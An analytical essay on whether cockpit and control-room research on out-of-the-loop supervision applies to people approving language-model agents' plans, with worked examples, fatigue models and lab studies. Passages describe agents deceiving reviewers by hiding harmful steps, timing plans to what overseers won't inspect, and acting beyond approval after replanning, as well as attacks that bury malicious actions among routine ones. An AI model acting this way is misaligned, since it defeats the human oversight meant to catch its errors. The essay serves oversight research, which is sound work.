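# Do out-of-the-loop findings from cockpits and control rooms apply to people overseeing language-model agents?

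## What the out-of-the-loop problem is and what an approval gate asks of people

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that leaves a supervisor of automation slow or unable to detect and correct its failures. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined it since at least the early 1980s, mostly in aircraft cockpits and the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants. In those settings, a computer does the routine work well for long stretches. The person watching it gradually stops following what it is doing, and then has to step in when it fails.

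A language-model agent pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a database or a command line, and reading the results. Many agents stop at certain points and wait for a person to accept or refuse what they propose. Such a stop is called an approval gate. Most production systems have such gates, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds these models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems and calls for overseers to stay alert to their own over-reliance.

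Some proposals for much more capable AI use a similar arrangement. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of bounded services, with no single general agent in charge. People still make the strategic decisions. The services draw up options with their costs, benefits and risks, and a person picks one and can revise the choice as circumstances change. Drexler expects competition to push people to leave fast tactical decisions to machines, but sees little such pressure on strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. If time is short, a decision maker could scan a menu of good options and make "a quick, gut choice".

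How much protection that choice gives depends on what a person can notice while briefly reading a plan they didn't write. Human-factors researchers have studied a related question about other machines for decades. How far do their findings apply to people who approve agents' plans and actions?

### Losing track, and why it happens

An out-of-the-loop supervisor mainly lacks situation awareness. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divided this into three levels, which are perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) keeps that division. A plant operator may see that the level in a tank has risen without realising that a valve has stuck, or may realise this and still not foresee that the tank will overflow in ten minutes.

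Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, split the out-of-the-loop problem into difficulty detecting that a system has failed and difficulty working out what state it is in. A person can have one difficulty without the other. For example, a pilot can hear an alarm at once but still need a minute to work out which mode the autopilot is in.

Researchers usually name four causes of the out-of-the-loop problem, including a shift from active to passive processing and poorer feedback. A 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris pointed to the shift to passive processing. People remember what they produce themselves better than what they only watch, which psychologists call the generation effect, and a lecture that NASA hosts applies this effect to operators who no longer make the control responses themselves. Automation can also worsen feedback by removing cues that manual work supplied, or by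 not showing what it is doing and why.

Automation complacency means checking automation less than its real failure rate warrants, usually after it has worked well. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System defines complacency partly as an attitude, a self-satisfaction based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, 2021). The first definition is easier to test because an experimenter can count checks but can't see self-satisfaction. Under that definition, someone who rarely checks a machine isn't complacent if it fails rarely enough to justify this.

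The last cause is that people lose skills they seldom use. Pilots who rarely fly by hand, for example, get worse at it. This loss is central to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that more advanced automation makes the remaining human contribution more crucial.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, apply the term "out-of-the-loop performance" even more broadly, to supervisory control, monitoring and passive information processing. By that standard, a person who approves an agent's plan is already partly out of the loop, however alert and well trained they are.

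### Levels and stages of automation

Level of automation means how much of a task the machine does and how much say the person keeps. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled vehicles for underwater search and recovery. In the form that later authors usually give it, the scale runs:

1. The person does everything without help.
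2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

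An approval gate is level 5 on the scale. Aviation's term for automation that acts only after the operator agrees is "management by consent". Drexler's menu of strategies is lower, at level 2 or 3, because the person still chooses among several courses. Intermediate levels once looked like a promising way to keep operators involved, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) explored them for that purpose.

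A single number doesn't show which part of the task the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore distinguishes four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An approval gate holds an agent at level 5, a moderate level, for acting. By then the agent has usually decided which files to read, read them and drawn its conclusions with almost no human involvement. The reviewer can veto the action but has little independent view of the facts behind it.

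The National Academies report the complaint that these scales treat people and machines as interchangeable, along with Kaber and Endsley's defence that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and allow the level to change over time. Jamieson and Skraaning raise a doubt that is harder to answer, and which they say Kaber shares, that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The scales' terms are still usable despite that objection, but predictions based on them need evidence from realistic work.

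### One agent task, step by step

Zhou and colleagues describe a basic cycle in which an agent takes in the current state, plans, acts through a tool, observes the result and updates the plan. Some systems use separate models for planning and execution. An orchestrator is the program or model that divides a task among agents or services and replans when results come in.

Suppose the office manager of a charity asks an agent to tidy the donor database and send the spring appeal. The manager supplies only a goal, an arrangement the National Academies call goal-based control.

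The agent looks at how the database is organised and writes a five-step plan to export the records, find duplicates, delete them, draft the letter and send it. If the system pauses here for the manager's approval, this is plan approval, a gate on a whole proposed course of action. The steps are sensible, so the plan is easy to accept, but the manager can't yet tell from it how many records the agent will delete or how it will decide that two records are duplicates.

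Next, the agent makes its tool calls. The export only reads data, so it runs without a stop. The agent then finds 412 duplicates and prepares to delete them. Deletion is hard to undo, and many systems would stop again for per-action approval, a gate on a single step. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation* describes a consumer version in which the to-do-list app displays "Delete 12 completed tasks?" every time the automation reaches that step, with one button to delete and one to cancel. Our manager can easily perceive the number 412. Understanding it would mean knowing that the agent matched records by surname and address, and so treated married couples as duplicates. Projection would mean foreseeing that some of those donors will lose their giving history.

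After the manager approves, the database deletes 352 records and returns an error for the other 60, which have tax receipts attached. The agent then changes its plan to detach the receipts before deleting those records. The goal is the same, but nobody has approved changes to tax receipts. One system would show the manager the revised plan, since plan approval can also come between rounds of replanning, while another would treat the change as a detail of a step already approved. How much the original approval is worth depends heavily on which design the system uses.

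All this time the manager could interrupt the agent. No gate prompts an interruption, so it depends on someone watching the trace, which is the record of the agent's steps, with or without the agent's own commentary. When there are too many operations to watch, or they run too fast, the person is "on the loop". The National Academies explain that nobody expects a person in this position to step in before an error happens, though they may still switch the system off or change its settings.

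Finally, the letters go out and the agent writes a report. A person reviewing the work afterwards can check that report, the trace or the database itself. If they find a mistake, they can still restore records from a backup, but they can't recall the letters. *Human intervention and review*, a help page from Magical, a company that sells agents, suggests, as a rule of thumb, that later review is enough when catching a mistake within 24 hours would be soon enough.

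Zhou and colleagues add another pattern, the escalation trigger, which lets the agent run until it meets a risk signal such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. This takes less of people's attention, but they have to rely on the trigger to fire at the right moments. One product can offer several of these arrangements. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has permission modes that range from full autonomy to approval of every tool call, so users partly choose how much oversight there is.

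### Taking over and giving consent

People use "oversight" for two different jobs, taking over a process that is failing and consenting to a proposal. Mitchell and colleagues trace the first to aviation, where the human in the loop prevents unintended harm, and the second to debates over autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions. Users of agents now have both jobs, often while doing their own work.

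To take over from automation, an operator has to notice, unprompted, that something is wrong, often while busy with another task, then find out what state the system is in and control it by hand. Meanwhile, the aircraft keeps flying or the reactor keeps heating. Most of the classic out-of-the-loop studies concern this job, and they typically measure whether people detect a failure and how fast and how well they recover.

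An approval gate pauses the work and requests a decision, so the reviewer knows when to look. The reviewer must know enough about the task to judge a proposal the agent produced from material the agent selected, but doesn't need to react quickly. The easiest answer is yes, because it lets the work continue. The obvious hazard is automation bias, which means following a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Reviewers can also become complacent. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users who face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

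So we can't assume the older findings apply just because both kinds of work are called "oversight". A result about slow manual recovery doesn't directly apply to a person who reads a plan while the system waits, but it is relevant to what happens after a bad approval. The office manager who finds 352 records missing and a batch of receipts unattached has to take over with little idea of how the database reached that state.

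A system that needs a person's consent can also persuade them to give it. Drexler separates advice optimised to produce a result from advice optimised to produce a result on the condition that the client accepts it. An adviser that aims at the result itself gains by playing down drawbacks and risks, since a rejected plan achieves nothing. Conditioning on acceptance removes that gain, because the expected value of an outcome given an action, E[V | a], does not depend on P(a), the probability that the client takes the action. Drexler is specifying a well-built adviser, and grants that competition for users may favour appealing advice over good advice. Mitchell and colleagues describe how training could have the same effect unintentionally. If it counts approvals as success, each approval from a tired reviewer reinforces plans that are confident and easy to skim.

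Approval gates also take time. Drexler, writing about AI research and development, distinguishes participating in a process, which can delay it, from guiding it by setting its aims and from monitoring it so that someone can intervene. An approval gate is a form of participation, so any organisation in a hurry has a reason to use fewer gates or rush the people who staff them.

### What it would mean for a finding to transfer

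A claim that cockpit findings "apply" to agents could mean at least three things. The first is that the same mechanism operates, so that a reviewer skims the forty-first plan because the first forty were fine, much as a pilot stops checking a reliable instrument. The second is that the effect has the same direction, for example that people miss more errors as the automation becomes more reliable. That could be true of agents through a different mechanism, if the errors of better agents are also harder to spot. The third is that the effect is the same size, so that a miss rate from a flight simulator could be used to estimate the miss rate at an approval gate.

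These can hold independently of each other. For example, passive processing might occur at a gate but do little harm if a clear written plan restores most of the understanding the reviewer lost by not writing it.

Anyone deciding whether to rely on an approval gate most needs to know how many bad proposals will get through it. For a given number of proposals, that depends on the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous or wrong proposals that the reviewer refuses or corrects, and on prevalence, which is the share of all proposals that are dangerous or wrong. Suppose a team handles 500 proposals a day with a catch rate of 80 per cent. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, one bad proposal gets through about every ten days. At one in 50, two get through every day. This calculation assumes that the catch rate stays the same when prevalence changes, which would need to be tested. A high catch rate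 also proves little unless we know how many sound proposals were refused, because a reviewer could catch every bad proposal by refusing all of them.

Agents differ from older automation in four ways that could change any of these answers. An agent can describe its plan in ordinary language before acting, whereas a pilot often has to infer what an autopilot will do from its modes and readings. Agents can produce proposals far faster than a person can examine them carefully. The model that makes a plan can write a fluent justification for it, so the reviewer may be judging the prose along with the plan. The model may also deceive the reviewer by leaving a dangerous step out of the plan or wording it so that the reviewer will approve it.

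## What theory predicts when the automation is a language-model planner

Whether those four differences matter depends on what causes the out-of-the-loop problem. If the main cause is that operators have only seconds to take over a moving aircraft, an agent that stops and waits for an answer largely avoids the problem. A pause helps much less if the cause is that people have to check work they no longer do themselves. Two accounts of the cause, from 1983 and 2010, are specific enough to compare with agent supervision condition by condition.

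### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which includes monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. Operators who only watch lose their touch at the controls, and are also slow to recall knowledge that daily work used to refresh.
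3. A working picture of the plant's current state takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get one.
4. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop monitoring closely once a system has worked acceptably for a long time.
5. The computer has the job because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable".

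Bainbridge concluded that automation gives operators a task that only someone still controlling the process could do. Operators may need the most training for the most successful systems, because those systems give them the least practice.

The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display applies fully to someone watching an agent's trace scroll past, but hardly at all to someone approving its requests, because each request prompts them to look. Approving a request takes no manual skill, but it does take knowledge of the work. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Many people who now review coding agents learned to program without them, so experiments with today's reviewers may overstate how well later reviewers will do.

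The difficulty of judging whether a decision is merely "acceptable" applies most directly to language-model agents. A reviewer can't repeat the work of an agent that has just read 200 files. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. A plan in ordinary language seems to let the person follow the agent's methods, provided it describes what the agent will really do, but it doesn't slow the agent to a rate the person can follow.

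An agent that replans after each error can also make the state of its task hard to judge. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. When the charity's database blocked the deletion of 60 records, the agent worked around the block, and a manager following its progress might have seen only that the job was nearly finished.

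The argument also depends on the automation rarely failing. Coding agents make plenty of ordinary mistakes, and Bainbridge noted that frequent alarms at least keep operators practised. However, fixing a failed test gives a programmer little practice at spotting a command that would leak a password. People also change what they ask for. In its analysis of Claude Code usage, Anthropic names increasingly ambitious tasks as one likely reason the agent works for longer stretches. Mistakes may therefore stay common on hard work while the dangerous requests that approval gates exist to stop remain rare.

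### Complacency and bias as problems of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained the two as overlapping effects of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias appears when a decision aid is imperfect. It leads to omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which the person follows wrong advice.

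Experts and beginners both show these effects. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams.

Most users of agents meet the condition about competing tasks, since they review requests in the middle of their own work. On this account, a dedicated reviewer with nothing else to do should do noticeably better. Agents are also usually right, but not always.

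A gate, though, interrupts the user with a request, so the user is unlikely to miss it, and competing work mostly affects how long they look at it. This account therefore predicts hasty approvals more than missed requests. In the review's terms, approving a bad proposal is a commission error. Omission errors return if the system requests approval only when some trigger fires, because the user gets no request when the trigger misses a problem and may assume that all is well. Designers who reduce the number of requests are therefore partly replacing commission errors with omission errors.

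### The case that the theory carries over

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that a working group at a 2025 seminar on human oversight described the familiar attention, workload and bias problems as "old human factors wine in a new bottle". Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, agrees that the old problems remain and adds five particular to AI.

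Endsley starts from her "automation conundrum", which is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. More automation can mean automating more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels or over longer sequences of tasks. Language-model agents have been moving in all four directions.

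The claim that AI "is still not that intelligent", one of the five ironies, was based on the ChatGPT of early 2023 and is a poor guide to current agents. There is reason for concern without it, because the conundrum predicts that oversight gets harder as the machine improves. The other four ironies are about people's understanding of the system. People have difficulty forming a mental model of a learned system, and the system can change after they have formed one. Its limits and biases are hidden, so people compensate for them badly. Natural language also makes it harder to tell how far to trust an answer.

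People are also poor judges of their own situation awareness. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. This is a problem for any gate that relies on reviewers to slow down when they feel unsure, because a reviewer can misunderstand a plan and still feel sure.

The irony about natural language applies most directly to agents. People normally judge how much to trust information by cues such as its source, its age and whether it conflicts with other data. A model's summary blends many sources into confident prose and can remove those cues. For example, the charity agent reported how many duplicates it had found but not how it had matched them. Bainbridge similarly worried that operators may learn little about the plant from a display they can take in without thinking.

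However, some of Endsley's evidence supports readable plans. She cites two meta-analyses in which making automation more transparent reduced out-of-the-loop problems and improved situation awareness. Her doubts about long explanations mostly concern people who must decide in real time and can't stop to read. A gate that waits for the reviewer removes that obstacle, if the reviewer has time to read.

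Mitchell and colleagues apply the theory to agents and argue that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight needs. This could also drive the feedback loop mentioned earlier, in which training on tired reviewers' approvals rewards plans that are easy to skim. Suppose reviewers look closely at a share *q* of plans, find the flaw in a share *d* of the flawed plans they look at closely, and approve everything else. They then approve every sound plan and a share 1 − *qd* of flawed plans. If approval is the training signal, a sound plan gets *qd* more reward on average than a flawed one. With *q* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.8, this difference is 0.72. If tired reviewers look closely at only a fifth of plans and *d* stays the same, it drops to 0.16. Training can also increase approval by making flaws harder to notice.

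This mechanism is plausible, but the paper reports no model that has drifted in this way. It would require developers to treat approvals as evidence of success. Mitchell and colleagues say that companies often evaluate deployed agents by task completion and user disapproval, which is similar but not the same. They also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly. The older theory has no equivalent risk, because an autopilot doesn't adjust its behavior to what the pilot is likely to miss.

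One of the three objections they also answer is that the cognitive effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. They also cite users' own reports of fading attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Neither is much evidence of how often people catch bad actions when asked to approve them. There is also some sign that people adapt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt more often. However, this moves them from giving consent to monitoring, so Bainbridge's point about watching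 quiet displays becomes relevant again.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. But they argue that an explanation helps only people who still have the attention and knowledge to use it, and that a wrong explanation can anchor their judgement. Tools also can't make up for a working day that is too long or a reviewer who lacks the right expertise.

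The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper answers that nobody has demonstrated alignment good enough for that, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training on human preferences can't be relied on because people prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these encourage over-reliance. It adds that developers are moving towards feedback from AI systems, which weakens human feedback as a corrective. But this shift also weakens the training loop the paper describes, unless the AI graders have learned from tired people's approvals.

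### An agent can usually wait

Bainbridge also makes much of the case against applying the theory to agents. The paper distinguishes processes by how long a person can leave them alone. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If a process can run on for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. A failure within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Bainbridge adds in the conclusion that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

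Most agent tasks are at the easy end of this range because, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes, the action stays paused until the reviewer decides. The reviewer can take the quarter of an hour that Bainbridge's operators needed. They can question the agent or run its plan in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no harm, and they can often undo the result. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that instead of passively watching an agent's steps, people work with a live, editable view of the application's verified state. The charity's manager could then look at the donor records instead of the agent's account of them.

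So the problem of regaining control within seconds may seldom arise. Waiting doesn't supply the knowledge needed to recognise a bad proposal, though.

Waiting also helps only if the system asks in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control. Changing a leaked password, for example, doesn't recover what someone has already copied with it. Other errors spread, and the damage grows until someone notices. An agent may push a wrong setting to a thousand servers, or write a false statement into a shared file that other agents then act on.

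Undoing an action also depends on noticing the mistake while a backup still exists and before much other work relies on it. Pausing isn't always safe either, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave half the records in each place. One of the seminar groups in Langer and colleagues' report, discussing software that matches applicants to jobs, found it hard to define a "safe state" for systems that don't run in real time. Questioning the agent also has a weakness, since the answers come from the model that wrote the plan.

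People can also reintroduce time pressure. The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* accepts that timing may be less strict for agents than in a control room, but predicts that people will often have to decide quickly and under stress. At an approval gate, the pressure usually comes from the number of requests and the reviewer's other work.

### How load and rarity add up

The two examples below are illustrations with invented figures.

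Suppose one person supervises 8 agents, each of which sends 15 requests an hour, and a proper review takes 40 seconds. The 120 requests would take 80 minutes to review, so even a reviewer with no breaks or other work can handle only 90 of them in an hour. If the agents wait for review, they get through about three-quarters of the work they could have done. To keep them from waiting, the reviewer has to cut the average review to 30 seconds, or to 15 seconds if half of each hour goes to other work.

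The overload is therefore dangerous only if someone chooses speed over review, which is easy to do when they can see the delay but not the risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each person's review load, tracking how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on them, and letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions.

Suppose that 2 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and that the reviewer catches 15 per cent of dangerous requests and refuses 3 per cent of harmless ones. The 15 per cent is close to the 13.6 per cent in an Anthropic test that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. On average, the reviewer makes 0.3 correct refusals and about 30 mistaken ones, so roughly 1 refusal in 100 is right. About 1.7 of the 2 dangerous requests get through.

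Such a reviewer gets almost no experience of correctly refusing a request. At 40 seconds per request, they would do so about once in every 37 hours of reviewing. Even with a 90 per cent catch rate, they would make about 17 mistaken refusals for each correct one. Someone who approved everything unread would make the right decision 99.8 per cent of the time, against 96.8 per cent for the reviewer who sometimes refuses, so overall accuracy is a useless measure of a gate. The real figures may be worse, because experiments suggest that the catch rate falls as targets become rarer.

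*Risks and Controls* and Mitchell and colleagues both suggest planting harmless test errors among the requests, to give reviewers practice and measure how often they catch errors. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were tests should reduce this loss of trust.

### A reviewer who tires

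If each review uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking for more reviews can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A software guard gives each action a risk score, lets those below a threshold run without review, and sends the rest to a person.

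The person's reliability depends on ℓ, the number of requests reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches its capacity, C. Each further request lowers the chance of a catch by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 50 per cent at the 50th request and reaches the minimum at the 65th.

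Lowering the guard's threshold lets fewer dangerous actions run unseen, but more requests reach a tired reviewer. Turan tried different thresholds and found that the safest one never sent the reviewer every action.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
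| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For example, suppose the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 80 per cent and one dangerous request is still to come. Reviewing another request first lowers the chance of catching the dangerous one by 0.02. If the added request has a probability *p* of being dangerous, reviewing it adds 0.8*p* to the expected number of dangerous requests caught. The extra review is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.025, or 1 in 40. If two dangerous requests are still to come, *p* has to be above 1 in 20.

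An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, when a guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time after 50 routine actions. When a guard sent only 26 per cent, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 routine actions. With enough routine actions, the attack succeeded about 80 per cent of the time against both guards.

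Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that no people took part. Turan also scored the guard on the same actions without modelling fatigue, counting each action that should have been blocked but ran unreviewed as 50 times worse than a false alarm. Under that scoring, the best policy was to send almost everything to a person. The advice reverses once the reviewer can tire, so the shape of a real reviewer's fatigue curve matters a great deal.

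The model has other limitations. Its reviewer never recovers, although a real one could take a break while the agents wait. About two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous, so the percentages aren't estimates for ordinary work. The labels are also open to dispute, since three language-model personas standing in for reviewers agreed only moderately. The pragmatic one rated 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The guard can only request a review or let the action run. A guard that could also block an action or confine it to a sandbox might make fewer requests without increasing risk as much.

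### Predictions to test

These arguments lead to eight predictions that experiments and usage records could test. The first two are about readable plans, the next three about the number and pace of decisions, the sixth about fluent explanations, and the last two about deceptive planners.

1. Reviewers will catch a wrong goal or a missing step in a written plan more often than a wrong file name, recipient or command option. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* makes the extreme version of this point, that someone approving a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error. Equal catch rates would count against it.
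2. Reviewers will do better if they can see the actual records or files as well as the agent's description of them. If the description alone works equally well, readable plans solve more of the problem than Bainbridge's argument suggests.
3. With the share of dangerous requests held constant, the catch rate will fall as the number of requests in a session grows, and rise again after a rest. A flat catch rate would undermine Turan's model.
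4. With the number of requests held constant, the catch rate will fall as dangerous requests become rarer.
5. Reviewers who have no other task and no deadline will catch more than those who are also doing their own work. If they don't, competition for attention isn't the main problem, and an agent's ability to wait is worth less than it seems.
6. A fluent explanation will increase approval of wrong proposals as well as right ones, unless it points the reviewer to evidence they can check independently. Explanations that raise the catch rate without raising refusals of sound proposals would refute this.
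7. Reviewers will catch fewer harmful steps that a planner has tried to hide than honest mistakes of similar seriousness. The gap should narrow when they can see evidence that the planner didn't write.
8. Models trained on approvals from hurried reviewers will write plans that are easier to approve but no sounder. If their plans become sounder at the same rate as those of models trained on careful reviews, the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe is weak or absent.

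## Laboratory experiments on levels of automation and monitoring

Psychologists tested versions of several of these predictions long before anyone supervised a language model. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. The system only advised some people. For others, it acted with their consent, acted unless they objected, or acted alone. One group worked without it. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to reach decisions. They had kept track of the facts but understood less of what those facts meant.

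Accounts differ on how the consent group did compared with the others. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that this group lost the most. A later meta-analysis, which shares two authors with that paper, coded the same experiment as a nearly steady decline as automation increased. That is hard to reconcile with the worst group being in the middle of the range. The experiment is therefore good evidence that automation reduces understanding, but poor evidence about whether asking for consent makes this better or worse.

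### Choosing and carrying out

Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation in one task. Thirty students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for each one that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to deal with. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times to ask the student what was going on.

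Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out, but only while the automation worked. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that people who had no part in carrying out the task recovered worse after the automation failed.

Recovery was worst at two levels where students lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to students thinking about later boxes and ignoring the present state of the system, including that the computer had stopped. At one of these levels, batch processing, the students had chosen the whole queue themselves. An approved plan is also a queue of future steps, so even someone who wrote the plan may be slow to notice that it no longer matches events.

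Performance was also worse when students and the computer drew up options jointly than when either did so alone. The pattern in overlooked boxes is less clear, because one of the two levels with the fewest overlooked boxes used joint planning. Joint planning seems to have hurt performance by taking more time. At a gate, where the agent waits, editing a plan together with the agent may do little harm beyond the extra time it takes.

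The level nearest to an approval gate was "blended decision making", in which the person and the computer shared the choice and the computer carried it out. Performance was not significantly different when the choice was shared than when the person or the computer made it alone. But students understood the state of the task better than under manual control, both at this level and at others where the computer did some or all of the choosing.

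That looks like the opposite of what Endsley and Kiris found, probably because the box task was so busy that any help with choosing gave students more time to look at the screen. If so, automation can reduce understanding by making people passive and increase it by freeing their attention. Freeing reviewers' attention at an approval gate will help only if they use the time they save to examine the agent's work, and most of them have other work to do.

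These comparisons between levels rest on little data. If the levels had equal shares of the trials, each had only six trials with failures.

### Confirming a wrong diagnosis

Manzey and his colleagues ran the laboratory experiment that most resembles an approval gate. They trained 56 engineering students to run a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which could develop nine kinds of fault. When an alarm went off, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair while keeping the system stable and doing two small side tasks.

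Fourteen students worked without help. The other three groups of 14 each had a different aid:

- One aid gave only a diagnosis.
- Another gave a diagnosis and a list of steps, which the student then carried out.
- The most automated aid gave the diagnosis and the steps, and carried the steps out itself once the student confirmed them.

The experimenters told students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Students could check by opening the relevant gauges, which stayed visible for ten seconds. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours. It then gave one wrong diagnosis, which the gauges plainly contradicted.

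Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. The rates were 43 per cent with the diagnosis-only aid, 50 per cent with the aid that listed steps and 36 per cent with the aid that acted after confirmation. With 14 students in each group, these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The aids still helped on ordinary faults, raising correct diagnoses to about 100 per cent, against 91 per cent for students working alone. On these figures, a student with an aid gets more diagnoses right overall unless the aid is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. For a gate, though, average accuracy matters less than accuracy on the bad proposals.

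Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every gauge they needed to spot the error. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Students who caught the error had spent longer on each gauge than they usually did, while those who missed it spent no longer than they did on a correct diagnosis. Requiring reviewers to open a changed file before approving it would therefore be a weak safeguard, since a similar rule would have stopped at most 7 of these 18 errors. Recording how long reviewers look might be more informative, because a reviewer who never slows down probably isn't reading closely.

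Students using the aid that acted on confirmation ordered repairs after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for students using the other two aids, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. They checked simple faults as thoroughly as the other students, but when a full check required intervening in the system to tell two possible faults apart, they tended to read the gauges and skip the intervention. The equivalent at an approval gate would be a reviewer who reads a script but doesn't try it in a sandbox.

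A second experiment gave 88 students the aid that acted on confirmation and varied whether they had seen it fail before the critical error. Of the 44 students who had never seen it fail, 9 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once, at the start of the session. The students who saw the early failure also checked more of the necessary information throughout, 97 per cent against 92 per cent. Their stated trust in the aid slowly recovered as it worked well again, but they didn't check less.

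This gives some support to the proposal to plant test errors among an agent's requests, and it partly answers Bainbridge's worry that artificial failures would destroy trust. But the experiment was small, and no student was followed for longer than one session. Whether the error came after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses made no significant difference, but a user of a coding agent may approve many more than 20 requests in a day.

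After the error, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis in this experiment, five had opened all the necessary gauges, but four of those five couldn't report the readings correctly. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was actually much lower. The aid's diagnosis seems to have replaced the gauge reading in their minds, yet they could have truthfully said that they had checked the gauges.

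### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

Experiments of this size give conflicting results, so Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. An aid counted as more automated if it covered later stages of the task, did more within a stage, or both.

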